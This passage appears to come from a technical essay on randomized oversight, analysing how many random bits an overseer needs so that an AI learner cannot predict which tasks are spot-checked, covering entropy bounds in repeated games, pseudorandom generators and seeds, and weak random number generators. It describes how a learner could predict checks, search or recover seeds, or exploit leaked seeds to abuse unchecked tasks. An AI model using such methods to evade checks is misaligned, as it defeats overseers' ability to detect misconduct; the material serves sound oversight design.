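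The same idea gives a rough correction to the redraw rule. If the overseer redraws every n observations, the learner gains up to nλ bits each time and keeps a share α of what it already had. Over many redraws its knowledge approaches nλ/(1 − α) bits, so to keep s bits hidden, the overseer must redraw within

(1 − α)(H − s) / λ

observations. In the example with a limit of 200, this gives 100 if half of the learner's knowledge carries over and only 20 if nine tenths does. Resemblance between tests can therefore cancel much of the saving from a template.

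Carry-over can be severe in malware detection, where some defences switch between several machine-learning models so that an attacker can't prepare for any one of them. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested several recent designs on Android and Windows malware. Attackers could still evade them at high rates, in some cases because malware that evaded one model also evaded others. An overseer can check for the same problem by giving a new test to two learners, only one of which has seen the earlier tests, and comparing their results.

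## How much fresh randomness a long run of checks needs

An overseer that replaces a 40-bit secret 50 times over 10,000 tasks uses 2,000 random bits. Whether that is enough depends on what the learner sees. The hardest learner to resist knows the policy, sees the result of every check and has unlimited computing power. To stay unpredictable to this learner, the overseer needs random bits in proportion to the number of tasks.

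### Matching pennies with too few random bits

Suppose the overseer and the learner play n rounds of matching pennies, and the overseer has only b random bits. Its choice in each round can depend only on those bits and the earlier moves. Budinich and Fortnow proved that if b is less than (1 − γ)n, the learner can win at least γ per round on average.

The learner applies the halving algorithm to the overseer's b random bits. It lists all 2ᵇ possible strings, predicts the move that most of them imply, and then crosses off every string that doesn't match the overseer's actual move.

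For example, an overseer with two random bits might use them to choose one of four sequences of heads (H) and tails (T). The learner bets on heads if there is a tie.

| Random bits | Overseer's moves | Learner's wrong guess | Learner's total winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | H H T H | Round 2 | 2 |
| 01 | H T H H | None | 4 |
| 10 | H T T T | Round 3 | 2 |
| 11 | T H H T | Round 1 | 2 |

If the bits are 10, the learner's first guess is right and leaves three sequences. Its second guess is also right and leaves two. Its third guess is wrong, but that leaves only one sequence, so it knows the fourth move. On average over the four strings, the learner wins 2.5 units.

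The proof shows that the learner always wins at least n − b units on average, which is 2 in this example. Suppose a fraction p of the remaining strings imply the majority's move. The learner wins the round with probability p, so its average gain is 2p − 1. It also narrows the list, multiplying the number of strings by p if it wins and by 1 − p if it loses. On average it therefore learns

p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

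bits about the overseer's string. This gain and the bits learned always add up to at least 1. At p = 1/2, the learner wins nothing on average but learns a full bit. At p = 1, it learns nothing but is sure to win. In between, the sum is more than 1, because the entropy curve is concave and so lies above the straight line between its endpoints.

Over n rounds, the winnings and the bits learned therefore add up to at least n. Since there are only b bits to learn, the winnings must be at least n − b.

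With 900 random bits for 1,000 rounds, the learner wins at least 100 units on average, so it predicts an average of at least 550 moves correctly, or 55%. With 32 bits, it wins at least 968 units on average and predicts at least 984 moves correctly, or about 98%. With b bits, the learner makes at most b/2 wrong predictions on average, half the halving algorithm's worst-case limit.

No learner can be sure of doing better. The overseer can use its bits to flip fair coins for the first b rounds and then play heads every time. On average, the learner predicts half of the first b rounds correctly and all of the later ones, which gives exactly 550 and 984 correct predictions in the two cases.

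No computer can list 2⁹⁰⁰ strings, and Budinich and Fortnow point out that the majority vote requires solving #P-hard problems. But 32 bits give only about 4.3 billion strings, which an ordinary computer can go through.

### Slightly biased coins

An overseer may have plenty of random bits that are all slightly biased. Hubáček and colleagues extended the lemma to this case by replacing the number of random bits with Shannon entropy. A player whose moves carry (1 − ε)n bits of entropy over n rounds loses at least ε per round to the best opponent.

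The loss can be much larger than ε if the player spreads its entropy evenly. Suppose it has 990 bits for 1,000 rounds. If it flips a fair coin in 990 rounds and plays heads in the other ten, it loses 0.01 per round. If every flip carries 0.99 bits, each coin lands on its more likely side 55.9% of the time, and an opponent that bets on that side wins 0.118 per round, nearly 12 times as much. For a nearly fair coin, the loss grows in proportion to the bias, while the missing entropy grows only with the square of the bias. So even a source with almost full entropy can leave the learner a useful advantage in every round.

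*Repeated games with bounded entropy* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) gives the general rule for two-player zero-sum games. Let U(h) be the best average result that a player can guarantee in one round with at most h bits of entropy. In a long game with an average of h bits per round, the player can guarantee approximately (cav U)(h), where cav U is the smallest concave function that is never below U. Its graph bridges the dips in U with straight lines. A player reaches a point on one of these lines by using more entropy in some rounds and less in others. In matching pennies, U(0.99) is −0.118 but (cav U)(0.99) is −0.01.

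Olivier Gossner and Nicolas Vieille generalized this result in 2002, as Arthaud recounts in *Playing repeated games with sublinear randomness* (2023). In their model, the player privately sees one draw from a fixed source each round, such as a toss of a biased coin, rather than choosing how to spread its entropy. The opponent knows the bias. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten supplies 0.469 bits per toss. A player that copied the tosses would lose 0.8 per round. If it saves up tosses and converts them into fewer, nearly fair ones, it can bring the loss close to 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. Later work by Mehrdad Valizadeh and Amin Gohari also allows the source to leak to the opponent.

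### Other zero-sum games

Matching pennies needs one bit of entropy per round. Hubáček and colleagues proved that if every equilibrium strategy for one round of a zero-sum game needs at least β bits of entropy, every equilibrium of the n-round game needs at least nβ bits. In rock-paper-scissors, β is log₂ 3, so 1,000 rounds need about 1,585 bits.

Players in a zero-sum game have nothing to gain by cooperating in later rounds. If their strategies in some round were not an equilibrium of the one-round game, one player could gain by changing its move in that round and playing its minimax strategy afterwards. That strategy guarantees at least the value of the game in every later round, so the player would lose nothing in those rounds. In an equilibrium of the long game, the players must therefore play a one-round equilibrium in every round, and each round uses β bits.

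A player that is short of entropy by a fixed percentage loses a fixed amount per round, however long the game is. If its total is 10% below nβ, it must use less than 95% of β in at least one round in 19. The opponent can beat the value of the game in each of those rounds and get at least that value in the rest. Hubáček and colleagues also show that the player can keep its loss at most proportional to the shortfall by using its minimax strategy in most rounds and fixed moves in the others.

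### The bound for 10,000 tasks

In the running example, suppose the learner sees the result of each task before it chooses what to do on the next. To ensure that the learner can never gain from abuse, every task must have at least a 0.1 chance of a check, given everything the learner has seen. Because the overseer makes only 1,000 checks on average across the 10,000 tasks, no task can have a higher chance, so each must have exactly 0.1. Each decision about whether to check then has 0.469 bits of entropy, and the whole run needs 4,690 bits.

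The argument for matching pennies also shows what happens if the overseer has fewer bits. Let q be the chance of a check on the next task, given what the learner knows. If the learner abuses a task only when q is below 0.1, its average gain is g × max(0, 1 − 10q). Writing h(q) for the entropy of the overseer's decision,

max(0, 1 − 10q) + 1.919 h(q) + q ≥ 1

for every q from 0 to 1, with equality at 0, 0.1 and 1. Now add this up over all 10,000 tasks. The entropies total at most b, and the chances of a check total 1,000. The learner's average gain is therefore at least 9,000 − 1.919b in units of g, or

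9,000g × (1 − b/4,690).

| Random bits | Learner's average gain, at least |
|---|---|
| 4,690 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 1,324g |
| 2,000 | 5,162g |
| 128 | 8,754g |
| 40 | 8,923g |

The last row agrees with the earlier estimate that a 40-bit seed lasts about 85 tasks, since after that the learner can abuse nine tenths of the remaining tasks.

The 2,000 bits come from 50 secrets of 40 bits each. The redraw rule's limit of 200 observations per secret is based on each observation leaking at most 0.1 bits. A learner that sees every result gets 0.469 bits from each, so the overseer needs more than 4,000 bits.

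Producing 4,690 bits of entropy can take more than 4,690 coin flips. Arthaud notes that drawing many low-entropy choices separately wastes random bits. An overseer can decide whether to make one check by comparing coin flips with the binary digits of 0.1 until they differ, which takes two flips on average, or 20,000 for the run. Drawing the whole list of checks at once can take fewer than 4,692 flips on average. But 20,000 bits are only 2.5 kilobytes, so an overseer with a good source of randomness can easily use the less efficient method.

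### Threats in place of randomness

Some non-zero-sum games need far fewer bits, because players can deter each other with threats. Hubáček and colleagues give an example that adds two moves, cooperate and punish, to matching pennies. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If one cooperates and the other chooses heads or tails, the cooperator gets −3 and the other gets 6. If both choose heads or tails, they play ordinary matching pennies for one unit. If only one player punishes, both get −3, and if both punish, each gets −4.

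In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both players to flip fair coins, which gives each an average payoff of zero. Over 1,000 rounds, one equilibrium is for both to cooperate in the first 999 and flip a coin only in the last. If either stops cooperating early, the other punishes it in every remaining round. A player that stops early gains 3 once, by getting 6 instead of 3, but then loses at least 3 from the punishment. Each player therefore uses one random bit instead of 1,000.

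This equilibrium depends on a threat that a player might not want to carry out, because punishing also hurts the punisher. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if every player would still want to follow its strategy after any history of play. In the last round of this game, the only equilibrium is to flip fair coins, so neither player can credibly threaten anything else. A player that deviates in the round before therefore faces no credible punishment, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. If threats must be credible, the players need all 1,000 bits. In games with more than one equilibrium per round, a player can sometimes credibly threaten to switch to one that is worse for its opponent.

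Arthaud proved that every game falls into one of these two cases. Either it has equilibria in which the number of random bits stays constant however many rounds there are, or in every equilibrium at least one player needs a number of bits that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, n. No game requires an amount that grows like √n or log n.

The proof depends on how severely players can punish each other. Randomizing sometimes lets a player hold an opponent to a lower payoff. But if the player's entropy grows more slowly than the number of rounds, its moves must be nearly fixed in almost all rounds. In a long game, it can therefore punish barely more severely than a player with no randomness.

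For two players, a constant number of bits is enough if the one-round game has an equilibrium without randomization. Otherwise, two conditions must both hold:

- Some mixture of fixed outcomes gives each player at least as much as it could secure against an opponent that doesn't randomize.
- Some one-round equilibrium gives at least one player more than the worst its opponent can force on it, so that the opponent has something to take away.

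Arthaud's count includes the randomness a player would need to carry out its threats, even if it never does. The constant bound that Hubáček and colleagues prove covers only the randomness used in actual play. The difference matters to an overseer that threatens to respond to misconduct with a long period of random checks. The overseer uses no random bits while the learner behaves, but it can't carry out the threat unless it has a way to get them.

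### Which kind of game oversight is

Even when it is not zero-sum, a basic inspection game needs a number of random bits that grows linearly with the number of rounds. Suppose each check lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, each undetected abuse lowers it by 20, and a check prevents the harm. The learner's payoffs are the same as in the running example. In the only one-round equilibrium, the overseer checks with probability 0.1 and the learner abuses with probability 0.05. The learner's average payoff is zero and the overseer's is −1.

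The learner can always get zero by behaving well, and the overseer can always limit its loss to 1 by checking, so neither can threaten the other with anything worse. The theorem of Hubáček and colleagues applies to any game in which the players' equilibrium payoffs equal the amounts they can guarantee themselves, as they do here. In every equilibrium for 10,000 tasks, the overseer therefore needs at least 4,690 bits of randomness.

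The overseer needs much less randomness if it can take away something the learner values. Suppose the learner also earns 0.1g for each task, the overseer gains 5 units from each task, and the overseer can suspend the learner, which leaves both with nothing. In one equilibrium, the overseer checks nothing until the last ten tasks, which it checks at random. If the learner abuses any earlier task, the overseer suspends it for the rest of the run. The learner gains g from the abuse but loses at least ten payments of 0.1g. The random checks take 4.7 bits instead of 4,690.

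But this equilibrium works only if the overseer notices the abuse. The theorems about threats assume that each player sees the other's move after every round, whereas an overseer that skips a check usually doesn't find out what it missed. Threats can replace random checks only where the overseer learns of abuse without checking, as when a customer complains about a missing payment. Otherwise, oversight is one of the games in which the number of random bits needed grows linearly with the number of rounds.

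The threat of suspension can still reduce the number of bits per task. If it raises the loss from being caught from 9g to 99g, the overseer needs to check only 1% of tasks. Each decision then needs 0.081 bits, and the whole run needs about 808. The total still grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but much more slowly.

An overseer may also be tempted to skip randomizing to save effort. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass showed, as Hubáček and colleagues recount, that a game may have no equilibrium if randomizing reduces a player's payoff. A player who randomizes in equilibrium does equally well with each of the moves it mixes, so even a small penalty for randomizing makes a fixed move more attractive, and the opponent can then exploit that move. An overseer can avoid this problem by committing in advance to random selection, or by automating it so that it takes no extra effort.

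### An algorithm that reuses a few bits

Kalyanaraman and Umans describe an algorithm that seems to contradict the linear bound. For a zero-sum game of T rounds with N strategies for each player and payoffs of 0 or 1, it needs only on the order of

log N + log log T + log(1/ε)

random bits. With high probability, its average loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy, chosen with hindsight, by at most about √(log N / T) + ε. In matching pennies, a player that always flips a fair coin loses half the rounds on average. The best fixed strategy does at least that well, so the guarantee would keep the opponent's success rate close to one half. Yet the lemma for matching pennies shows that an opponent can predict nearly every move of a player with so few bits.

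The algorithm adjusts its probabilities after each round, giving less weight to strategies that would have done badly. It then draws its moves using random numbers that are almost pairwise independent, meaning that any two are nearly independent but larger groups may not be.

A simplified version for matching pennies needs ten random bits for 1,000 rounds. The player writes the round number in binary and adds up the random bits in the positions where that number has a 1. It plays heads if the sum is even and tails if it is odd. Each move is then a fair coin flip, and any two moves are independent. An opponent that fixed its guesses in advance gets 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, the same as it would against 1,000 separate coin flips.

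An opponent that watches does far better. Since 3 = 1 + 2, the move in round 3 follows from the moves in rounds 1 and 2. The opponent can work out every move this way except those in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. It guesses those ten and gets five wrong on average, so it predicts 99.5% of all moves correctly, which is exactly the minimum the lemma guarantees against a player with ten bits.

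So the two results hold against different opponents. Kalyanaraman and Umans call their opponent adaptive, but their proof averages over the player's draws while holding the opponent's moves fixed. That is valid if the opponent reacts only to the player's changing probabilities, but not if it reacts to the moves the player actually drew, as the learner in the lemma does to win.

An overseer that keeps the results of all checks secret until the end of a run could therefore manage with very few bits. It would also have to delay any penalty, since an immediate one would show the learner that a check took place. The algorithm also doesn't require the overseer to know the payoffs in advance, and it can do better than the minimax guarantee against a learner that plays badly. But if results reach the learner during the run, the overseer needs fresh randomness.

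### Patience as a horizon

The linear bound counts every round equally. If players discount later payoffs, a finite number of bits can be enough even for an endless game. Budinich and Fortnow consider players who flip fair coins for n rounds and then follow a fixed pattern. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, an opponent that wins every round after the first n gains a total of δⁿ/(1 − δ). To keep this below ε, the players need

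n > log(ε(1 − δ)) / log δ

random bits each. The table shows the number of bits that keeps the later winnings below the value of one win today, so that ε = 1.

| Value of each round relative to the one before | Random bits needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 |

Each n is an effective horizon, beyond which the players have little reason to care about predictability. A more patient player has a longer horizon, and the number of random bits needed grows in proportion to that horizon.

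This calculation values the learner's gains as of the first round, which may not suit an overseer. Suppose the learner's discount factor is 0.99, and the overseer draws independent checks for the first 459 tasks and then checks every tenth task. This takes only 215 bits. At the start, the learner values all its opportunities after task 459 at less than g in total. But once it reaches task 460, having lost nothing by watching the earlier tasks, it can abuse nine tenths of the remaining 9,541 tasks and gain about 8,587g, counting every task equally.

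The learner's discounting therefore reduces the number of random bits needed only if the overseer also discounts its own later losses. If the learner sees every result, an overseer that cares equally about every task needs all 4,690 bits, however impatient the learner is.

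## Stretching a short seed with cryptography

The learner that forces an overseer to use 4,690 random bits has unlimited computing power. Real learners don't, so an overseer can generate a whole run of checks from a short seed if the seed would take them too long to work out.

Suppose the overseer expands a 128-bit seed into all 10,000 decisions of the running example. At 0.469 bits per task, a learner with unlimited computing power could identify the seed after about 128/0.469 ≈ 273 tasks and predict the other 9,727 decisions. Those decisions are protected only by the amount of computation needed to find the seed.

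### Trying every seed

The simplest attack is to try seeds one at a time, computing the checks that each would produce and comparing them with the real ones. If there are 2ᵏ equally likely seeds and the learner has time to try t of them, it finds the right one with probability t/2ᵏ. With t = 2⁸⁰ and k = 128, this is 2⁻⁴⁸, or one in 281 trillion. A million computers that each tried a billion seeds per second would take 38 years to try 2⁸⁰ seeds.

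| Seed length in bits | Tasks that determine the seed | Chance of success after 2⁴⁰ trials | Chance of success after 2⁸⁰ trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 85 | Certain | Certain |
| 64 | 136 | 1 in 17 million | Certain |
| 80 | 171 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | Certain |
| 128 | 273 | 2⁻⁸⁸ | 2⁻⁴⁸ |
| 256 | 546 | 2⁻²¹⁶ | 2⁻¹⁷⁶ |

Lengthening the seed from 64 bits to 128 only doubles the number of tasks needed to determine it, but multiplies the work of a full search by 2⁶⁴. A large quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm to search 2ᵏ seeds in roughly 2^(k/2) steps, so an overseer worried about this can use 256 bits.

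The formula t/2ᵏ applies to a learner that has no shortcut. Whether a shortcut exists depends on how the overseer expands the seed.

### Unpredictable and indistinguishable

A cryptographic generator G turns a random seed into a longer string of n bits, y₁ to yₙ. The overseer wants those bits to be as good as coin flips against any learner with realistic computing power. Cryptographers have defined this requirement precisely in two ways.

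Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, as Hubáček and colleagues recount, required that no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit from the earlier ones. In the version that Budinich and Fortnow use, every efficient predictor D, every position i and every c > 0 must satisfy

Pr(D(y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) = yᵢ) ≤ 1/2 + 1/nᶜ

once n is large enough. "Efficient" means that D is a circuit whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of n.

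Andrew Yao required instead that no efficient test can tell the generator's output from coin flips. A test C reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1. For every efficient C and every c > 0,

|Pr(C(generator output) = 1) − Pr(C(coin flips) = 1)| < 1/nᶜ

once n is large enough.

In 1982, Yao proved that the two conditions are equivalent, although his seems stricter because a test may check for any kind of pattern. A predictor is easy to turn into a test, which runs the predictor on the first i − 1 bits and outputs 1 if the guess for bit i is correct. On coin flips, the test outputs 1 half the time.

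Turning a test into a predictor takes more work. Suppose the chance that C outputs 1 is higher by ε on the generator's output than on coin flips. Let pᵢ be the chance that C outputs 1 on a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose remaining n − i bits are coin flips. Then p₀ is the chance for pure coin flips and pₙ for pure generator output, so pₙ − p₀ = ε. The n steps from p₀ to pₙ add up to ε, so at least one step from pᵢ₋₁ to pᵢ is an increase of ε/n or more.

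The predictor for that bit i works as follows:

1. It takes the i − 1 bits it has seen, flips a coin for a provisional bit b, and flips more coins for all later positions.
2. It runs C on the result.
3. It predicts b if C outputs 1, and the opposite of b if C outputs 0.

If b happens to equal the generator's bit, C outputs 1 with probability pᵢ. Averaged over right and wrong values of b, C outputs 1 with probability pᵢ₋₁. So when b is wrong, the probability must be 2pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ. The predictor is therefore right with probability

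½pᵢ + ½(1 − 2pᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ) = ½ + pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁,

which is at least ½ + ε/n.

The conversion divides the test's margin by n, the length of the string in bits. For a string of 20,000 bits, a test with a margin of 0.1 guarantees only a predictor that is right 50.0005% of the time. The definitions allow for this loss because they rule out every margin of the form 1/nᶜ.

### A successful learner is a test

Yao's condition is useful to an overseer because any learner that exploits a weakness in the generator also provides a test that detects it. Budinich and Fortnow prove this for matching pennies by simulating the game, and the same argument works for the running example.

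Suppose an efficient learner gains A on average over 10,000 tasks when a generator decides the checks. If the checks were truly independent, its average gain would be zero. To build a test, pick one task at random, replay the run up to that task with the bits under test, and note the learner's gain on it, which is g, 0 or −9g. Then output 1 with probability (gain + 9g)/10g. The test outputs 1 more often on the generator's bits than on coin flips, by a margin of

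A / (10,000 × 10g) = A / 100,000g.

If no test within the learner's computing budget has a margin above 2⁻⁴⁸, then A is at most 100,000g × 2⁻⁴⁸, which is less than a billionth of g over the whole run. A learner with unlimited computing power would gain at least 8,754g against the same 128 bits.

### Building a generator from a one-way function

Budinich and Fortnow describe a generator built from a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that rearranges the strings of a given length, so each string has exactly one inverse. The seed is two strings, x and y. The generator applies f to x repeatedly to get f(x), f(f(x)) and so on up to fⁿ(x). It gets one bit from each result, which records whether the number of positions where both the result and y have a 1 is odd or even. It outputs these bits in reverse order, starting with the one from fⁿ(x).

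The reverse order is essential because a learner that knew f³(x) could apply f to work out every bit already used, but would have to invert f to get f²(x), which supplies the next bit. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that guessing the odd-or-even bit noticeably better than chance would let an attacker recover the whole string. So a learner that predicts the next check can invert f. If nobody can invert f, the output is unpredictable, and by Yao's theorem no efficient test can tell it from coin flips.

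Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed in 1999 that any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, with a seed as short as n^δ bits for any δ > 0. A one-way function is also necessary, because a generator is itself one. Anyone who could find a seed for a given output could distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, since at least half of all strings of that length have no seed.

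For a million output bits, δ = 1/2 gives a seed of 1,000 bits, while δ = 1/4 gives 32 bits, which an ordinary computer can search. The theorem allows both exponents "for sufficiently large n", but it doesn't give a seed length for any particular run, so the overseer still has to compare its seed with the learner's computing power.

### Pseudorandom functions

A generator produces its bits in a fixed order, but an overseer may need to decide about task 4,172 without computing the 4,171 decisions before it. The learner may also be able to choose the order or even the labels of its tasks. Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Micali solved both problems in 1986 with pseudorandom functions.

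A family of pseudorandom functions has one function for each seed. Anyone with the seed can quickly compute the function's value at any input. An efficient observer without the seed can't tell the function from one chosen at random from all possible functions, even if it can ask for values at inputs of its choice. The definition therefore covers a learner that probes as well as one that only watches.

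The construction uses a generator that turns a 128-bit seed into 256 bits. The overseer splits the 256 bits into a left half and a right half, treats each half as a new seed, and repeats. This makes a binary tree, and 14 levels give 16,384 leaves, enough for 10,000 tasks. To decide whether to check task 4,172, the overseer writes the number in binary as 01000001001100 and goes left at each 0 and right at each 1. It reads the 128 bits at the leaf as a binary fraction and checks the task if the fraction is below 0.1. Each decision takes 14 runs of the generator, and the overseer doesn't need to store the tree.

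An efficient learner can't predict new values of a pseudorandom function noticeably better than chance. The values of a truly random function are independent, so a learner that could make such predictions could tell the two kinds of function apart, which no efficient learner can do. The family has only 2¹²⁸ functions, however, so the halving algorithm would make at most 128 mistakes. After a few hundred tasks, the learner has enough information to predict the function's values but can't process it in time.

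Decatur and colleagues exploit this gap to design rules that an efficient learner needs many extra observations to learn. Each rule has one part that is a pseudorandom function and another that contains the function's seed in a thinly spread code. A learner with unlimited computing power can work out the seed from the function's values, but an efficient learner has to collect it slowly from the code. An overseer can accidentally create the same weakness, for example if its software occasionally writes part of the seed to a log. The learner then gets the seed without breaking any cryptography.

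### If one-way functions do not exist

Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. Research on repeated games and impersonation has found the same dividing line.

Budinich and Fortnow prove that if one-way functions exist and both players are efficient, n rounds of matching pennies have an approximate equilibrium in which each player uses only n^δ random bits. For any c the designer chooses and large enough n, neither player can gain more than 1/nᶜ per round by deviating. If one-way functions don't exist, Yao's theorem implies that every such short-seeded strategy can be predicted efficiently, and a player that uses the predictor wins.

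Hubáček and colleagues extend the second half to every repeated two-player zero-sum game in which good play requires randomness. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient player can beat any efficient opponent whose randomness grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The player observes the opponent's moves and reconstructs its few random bits until the opponent's strategy is effectively deterministic, then plays the best response. The theorem guarantees only a gain per round that does not shrink faster than a power of n, while a player with unlimited computation gains in proportion to the missing randomness. They leave open how much of that larger gain an efficient player can get.

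The reconstruction relies on the learning algorithm that Naor and Rothblum developed for impersonation. They proved that an efficient Eve can learn to impersonate every efficient Bob if and only if one-way functions don't exist. The map from Bob's secret and coin flips to his messages is easy to compute. If no function is one-way, Eve can run this map backwards to find secrets that fit what she has seen, and use them to predict his next message. She then needs no more observations than their upper bound for an unlimited Eve, up to a constant factor. (Their theorem uses slightly weaker one-way functions, which need to be hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths.)

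For an overseer, this means that without one-way functions, no clever design can replace fresh randomness when an efficient learner sees every result.

### Logarithmic seeds against a fixed time limit

A cryptographic generator has to withstand learners that use any polynomial amount of time. If the overseer knows a specific limit on the learner's time, the seed can be shorter still.

Budinich and Fortnow use what they call a complexity generator. It stretches a seed of C log n bits, for some constant C, into n bits that no circuit with n gates can tell from coin flips with a margin of 1/n or more. To handle learners with circuits of up to nᵏ gates, the overseer needs a seed of a little more than Ck log n bits. The existence of such generators is equivalent to the assumption that some problem solvable in time 2^(O(l)) on inputs of l bits requires circuits of at least 2^(εl) gates, for some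 ε > 0.

Such short seeds are possible for the same reason as Lipton and Young's short lists, but their proof shows only that such a list exists, while a complexity generator computes one.

The drawback is that the overseer must do more computation than the learner. The theorem doesn't specify C, but suppose it is 1.5. For 10,000 tasks and a learner limited to n² = 10⁸ steps, the seed needs about 40 bits, and the overseer may need around 10¹² steps to expand it. A learner that could run 10¹² steps could try every seed. With a cryptographic generator, the overseer's work stays small even if the learner has far more computing power.

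### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about how hard such searches must be. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999, which states that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn).

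Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, describes OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it takes time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n, which refutes the hypothesis and its stronger version for longer conditions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies' algorithms also count solutions, and both results have machine-checked proofs in the language Lean. Simpler proofs followed within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports another from late November.

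The refutation rules out generators that have linear-size circuits and take exponential time to break. Suppose a generator expands k bits to 2k bits using a circuit with 10k gates. A learner that has seen the output can write a 3-SAT formula with one variable for each seed bit and each gate, or 11k variables in total. For each gate, it adds a few short conditions that make the gate's output consistent with its inputs, and it then fixes the output bits to the values it saw. Any solution to the formula gives a seed that fits the output. The new algorithm solves the formula in time 2^(o(k)), which is less than 2^(ck) for every c > 0 once k is large enough.

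The formula can also be used to test whether a string came from the generator. It always has a solution if the string did, but for a random string of 2k bits it has one with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. So no generator can have both a circuit of linear size and exponential security. This rules out exponential security for generators whose output is only a constant factor longer than the seed and whose output bits each depend on a fixed number of seed bits.

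A slightly larger circuit resists the attack. With k log k gates, the formula has about k log k variables, and the exponent in OpenAI's bound becomes roughly k √(log k) log log k. This is more than k, so trying all 2ᵏ seeds is faster. Fortnow points out the same limit for other hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. Translating them into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods.

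One-way functions may still exist. The standard definition requires only that no polynomial-time algorithm inverts them, and the new algorithm takes far longer than polynomial time. The algorithm also doesn't refute the assumption behind logarithmic seeds, which concerns problems solvable in exponential time. Those problems needn't be expressible as short 3-SAT formulas.

Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), by Fortnow's co-blogger William Gasarch, suggests replacing the hypothesis with a weaker one, that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(nᶜ). A generator with that kind of security could still use a fairly short seed. If the best attack on a generator with a k-bit seed took 2^(√k) steps, a seed of 80² = 6,400 bits would force the learner to take 2⁸⁰ steps. That seed is longer than the 4,690 bits of fresh randomness that 10,000 tasks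 need, but far shorter than the 469,000 bits that a million tasks need.

### Seeds of practical size

The refutation has no effect on a 128-bit seed, because no computer could store a formula large enough for OpenAI's algorithm to do anything except try every possibility. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the simpler version is an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables, and the faster version for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. For comparison, a billion variables is about 2³⁰.

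The running-time formula suggests the same even without these thresholds. For a million variables, log₂ n is 19.9, so log log n / √(log n) is 4.32/4.46 = 0.97. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would fall by only 3%. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use.

### AI and the search for shortcuts

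A direct attack on a particular generator could matter much more to an overseer than a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. AI systems have begun to contribute to such work. Willison (2026) reported on 1 August that Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to discover cryptographic weaknesses, using $100,000 in tokens. In late November, Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the mathematical puzzles intended to protect data from quantum computers. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, sees no immediate threat, because these puzzles are a new generation and not the ones in current use.

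Designers need such puzzles mainly for public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret. An overseer that expands its own seed doesn't need public keys, so it can use a block cipher or a hash function, which has less mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit.

Even so, nobody has proved that any generator is secure. In *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, benwr (2026) stresses that cryptography depends on problems that people only suspect are hard, and that someone could find a fast algorithm at any time. Gasarch's post shows how weak the evidence for such suspicions can be. Three popular hardness assumptions, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, were refuted in the same month, and the main evidence for all three had been that many people had tried and failed to find better algorithms.

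The improvements were tiny, however. For 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, Anthropic reduced the time from n² to n^1.9992. That saves about 1% for a list of a million numbers if the constants are equal. Fortnow has long expected AI to deliver most of the benefits of P = NP without destroying cryptography, and he still believes that settling P versus NP will take techniques that AI won't find on its own.

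An overseer is also less exposed to future algorithms than someone who encrypts a document. An attacker can store an encrypted document and read it years later, when a better algorithm appears, but an algorithm discovered next year can't help a learner with this year's tasks.

The overseer can also XOR the outputs of two generators of unrelated design, each with its own independent seed (the result is 1 where their bits differ and 0 where they match). The combined output is as secure as the stronger generator, but the second seed requires another 128 random bits.

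For 10,000 tasks, though, 2.5 kilobytes of true randomness are enough, so the overseer can avoid the assumption. A seed is more useful when several machines must make the same selection without communicating, or when outsiders want to audit the selection. For an audit, the overseer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed beforehand and the seed itself afterwards, so anyone can recompute which tasks it should have checked.

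## Weak generators and small seeds that were predicted

Expanding a seed safely requires a cryptographic generator, and the default random number functions in most programming languages aren't cryptographic. Their designers wanted speed and output that passes statistical tests. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) points out that secure and insecure generators can pass the same tests, so the tests are a poor guide to security. The number of outputs a learner needs before it can predict the next one is a more useful measure. Researchers have measured this for two common families of generator by training neural networks on their output.

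### Linear congruential generators

A linear congruential generator multiplies its last number by a constant a, adds another constant c, and keeps the remainder after division by m:

next x = (a × x + c) mod m

With m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, starting from 1, it produces

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

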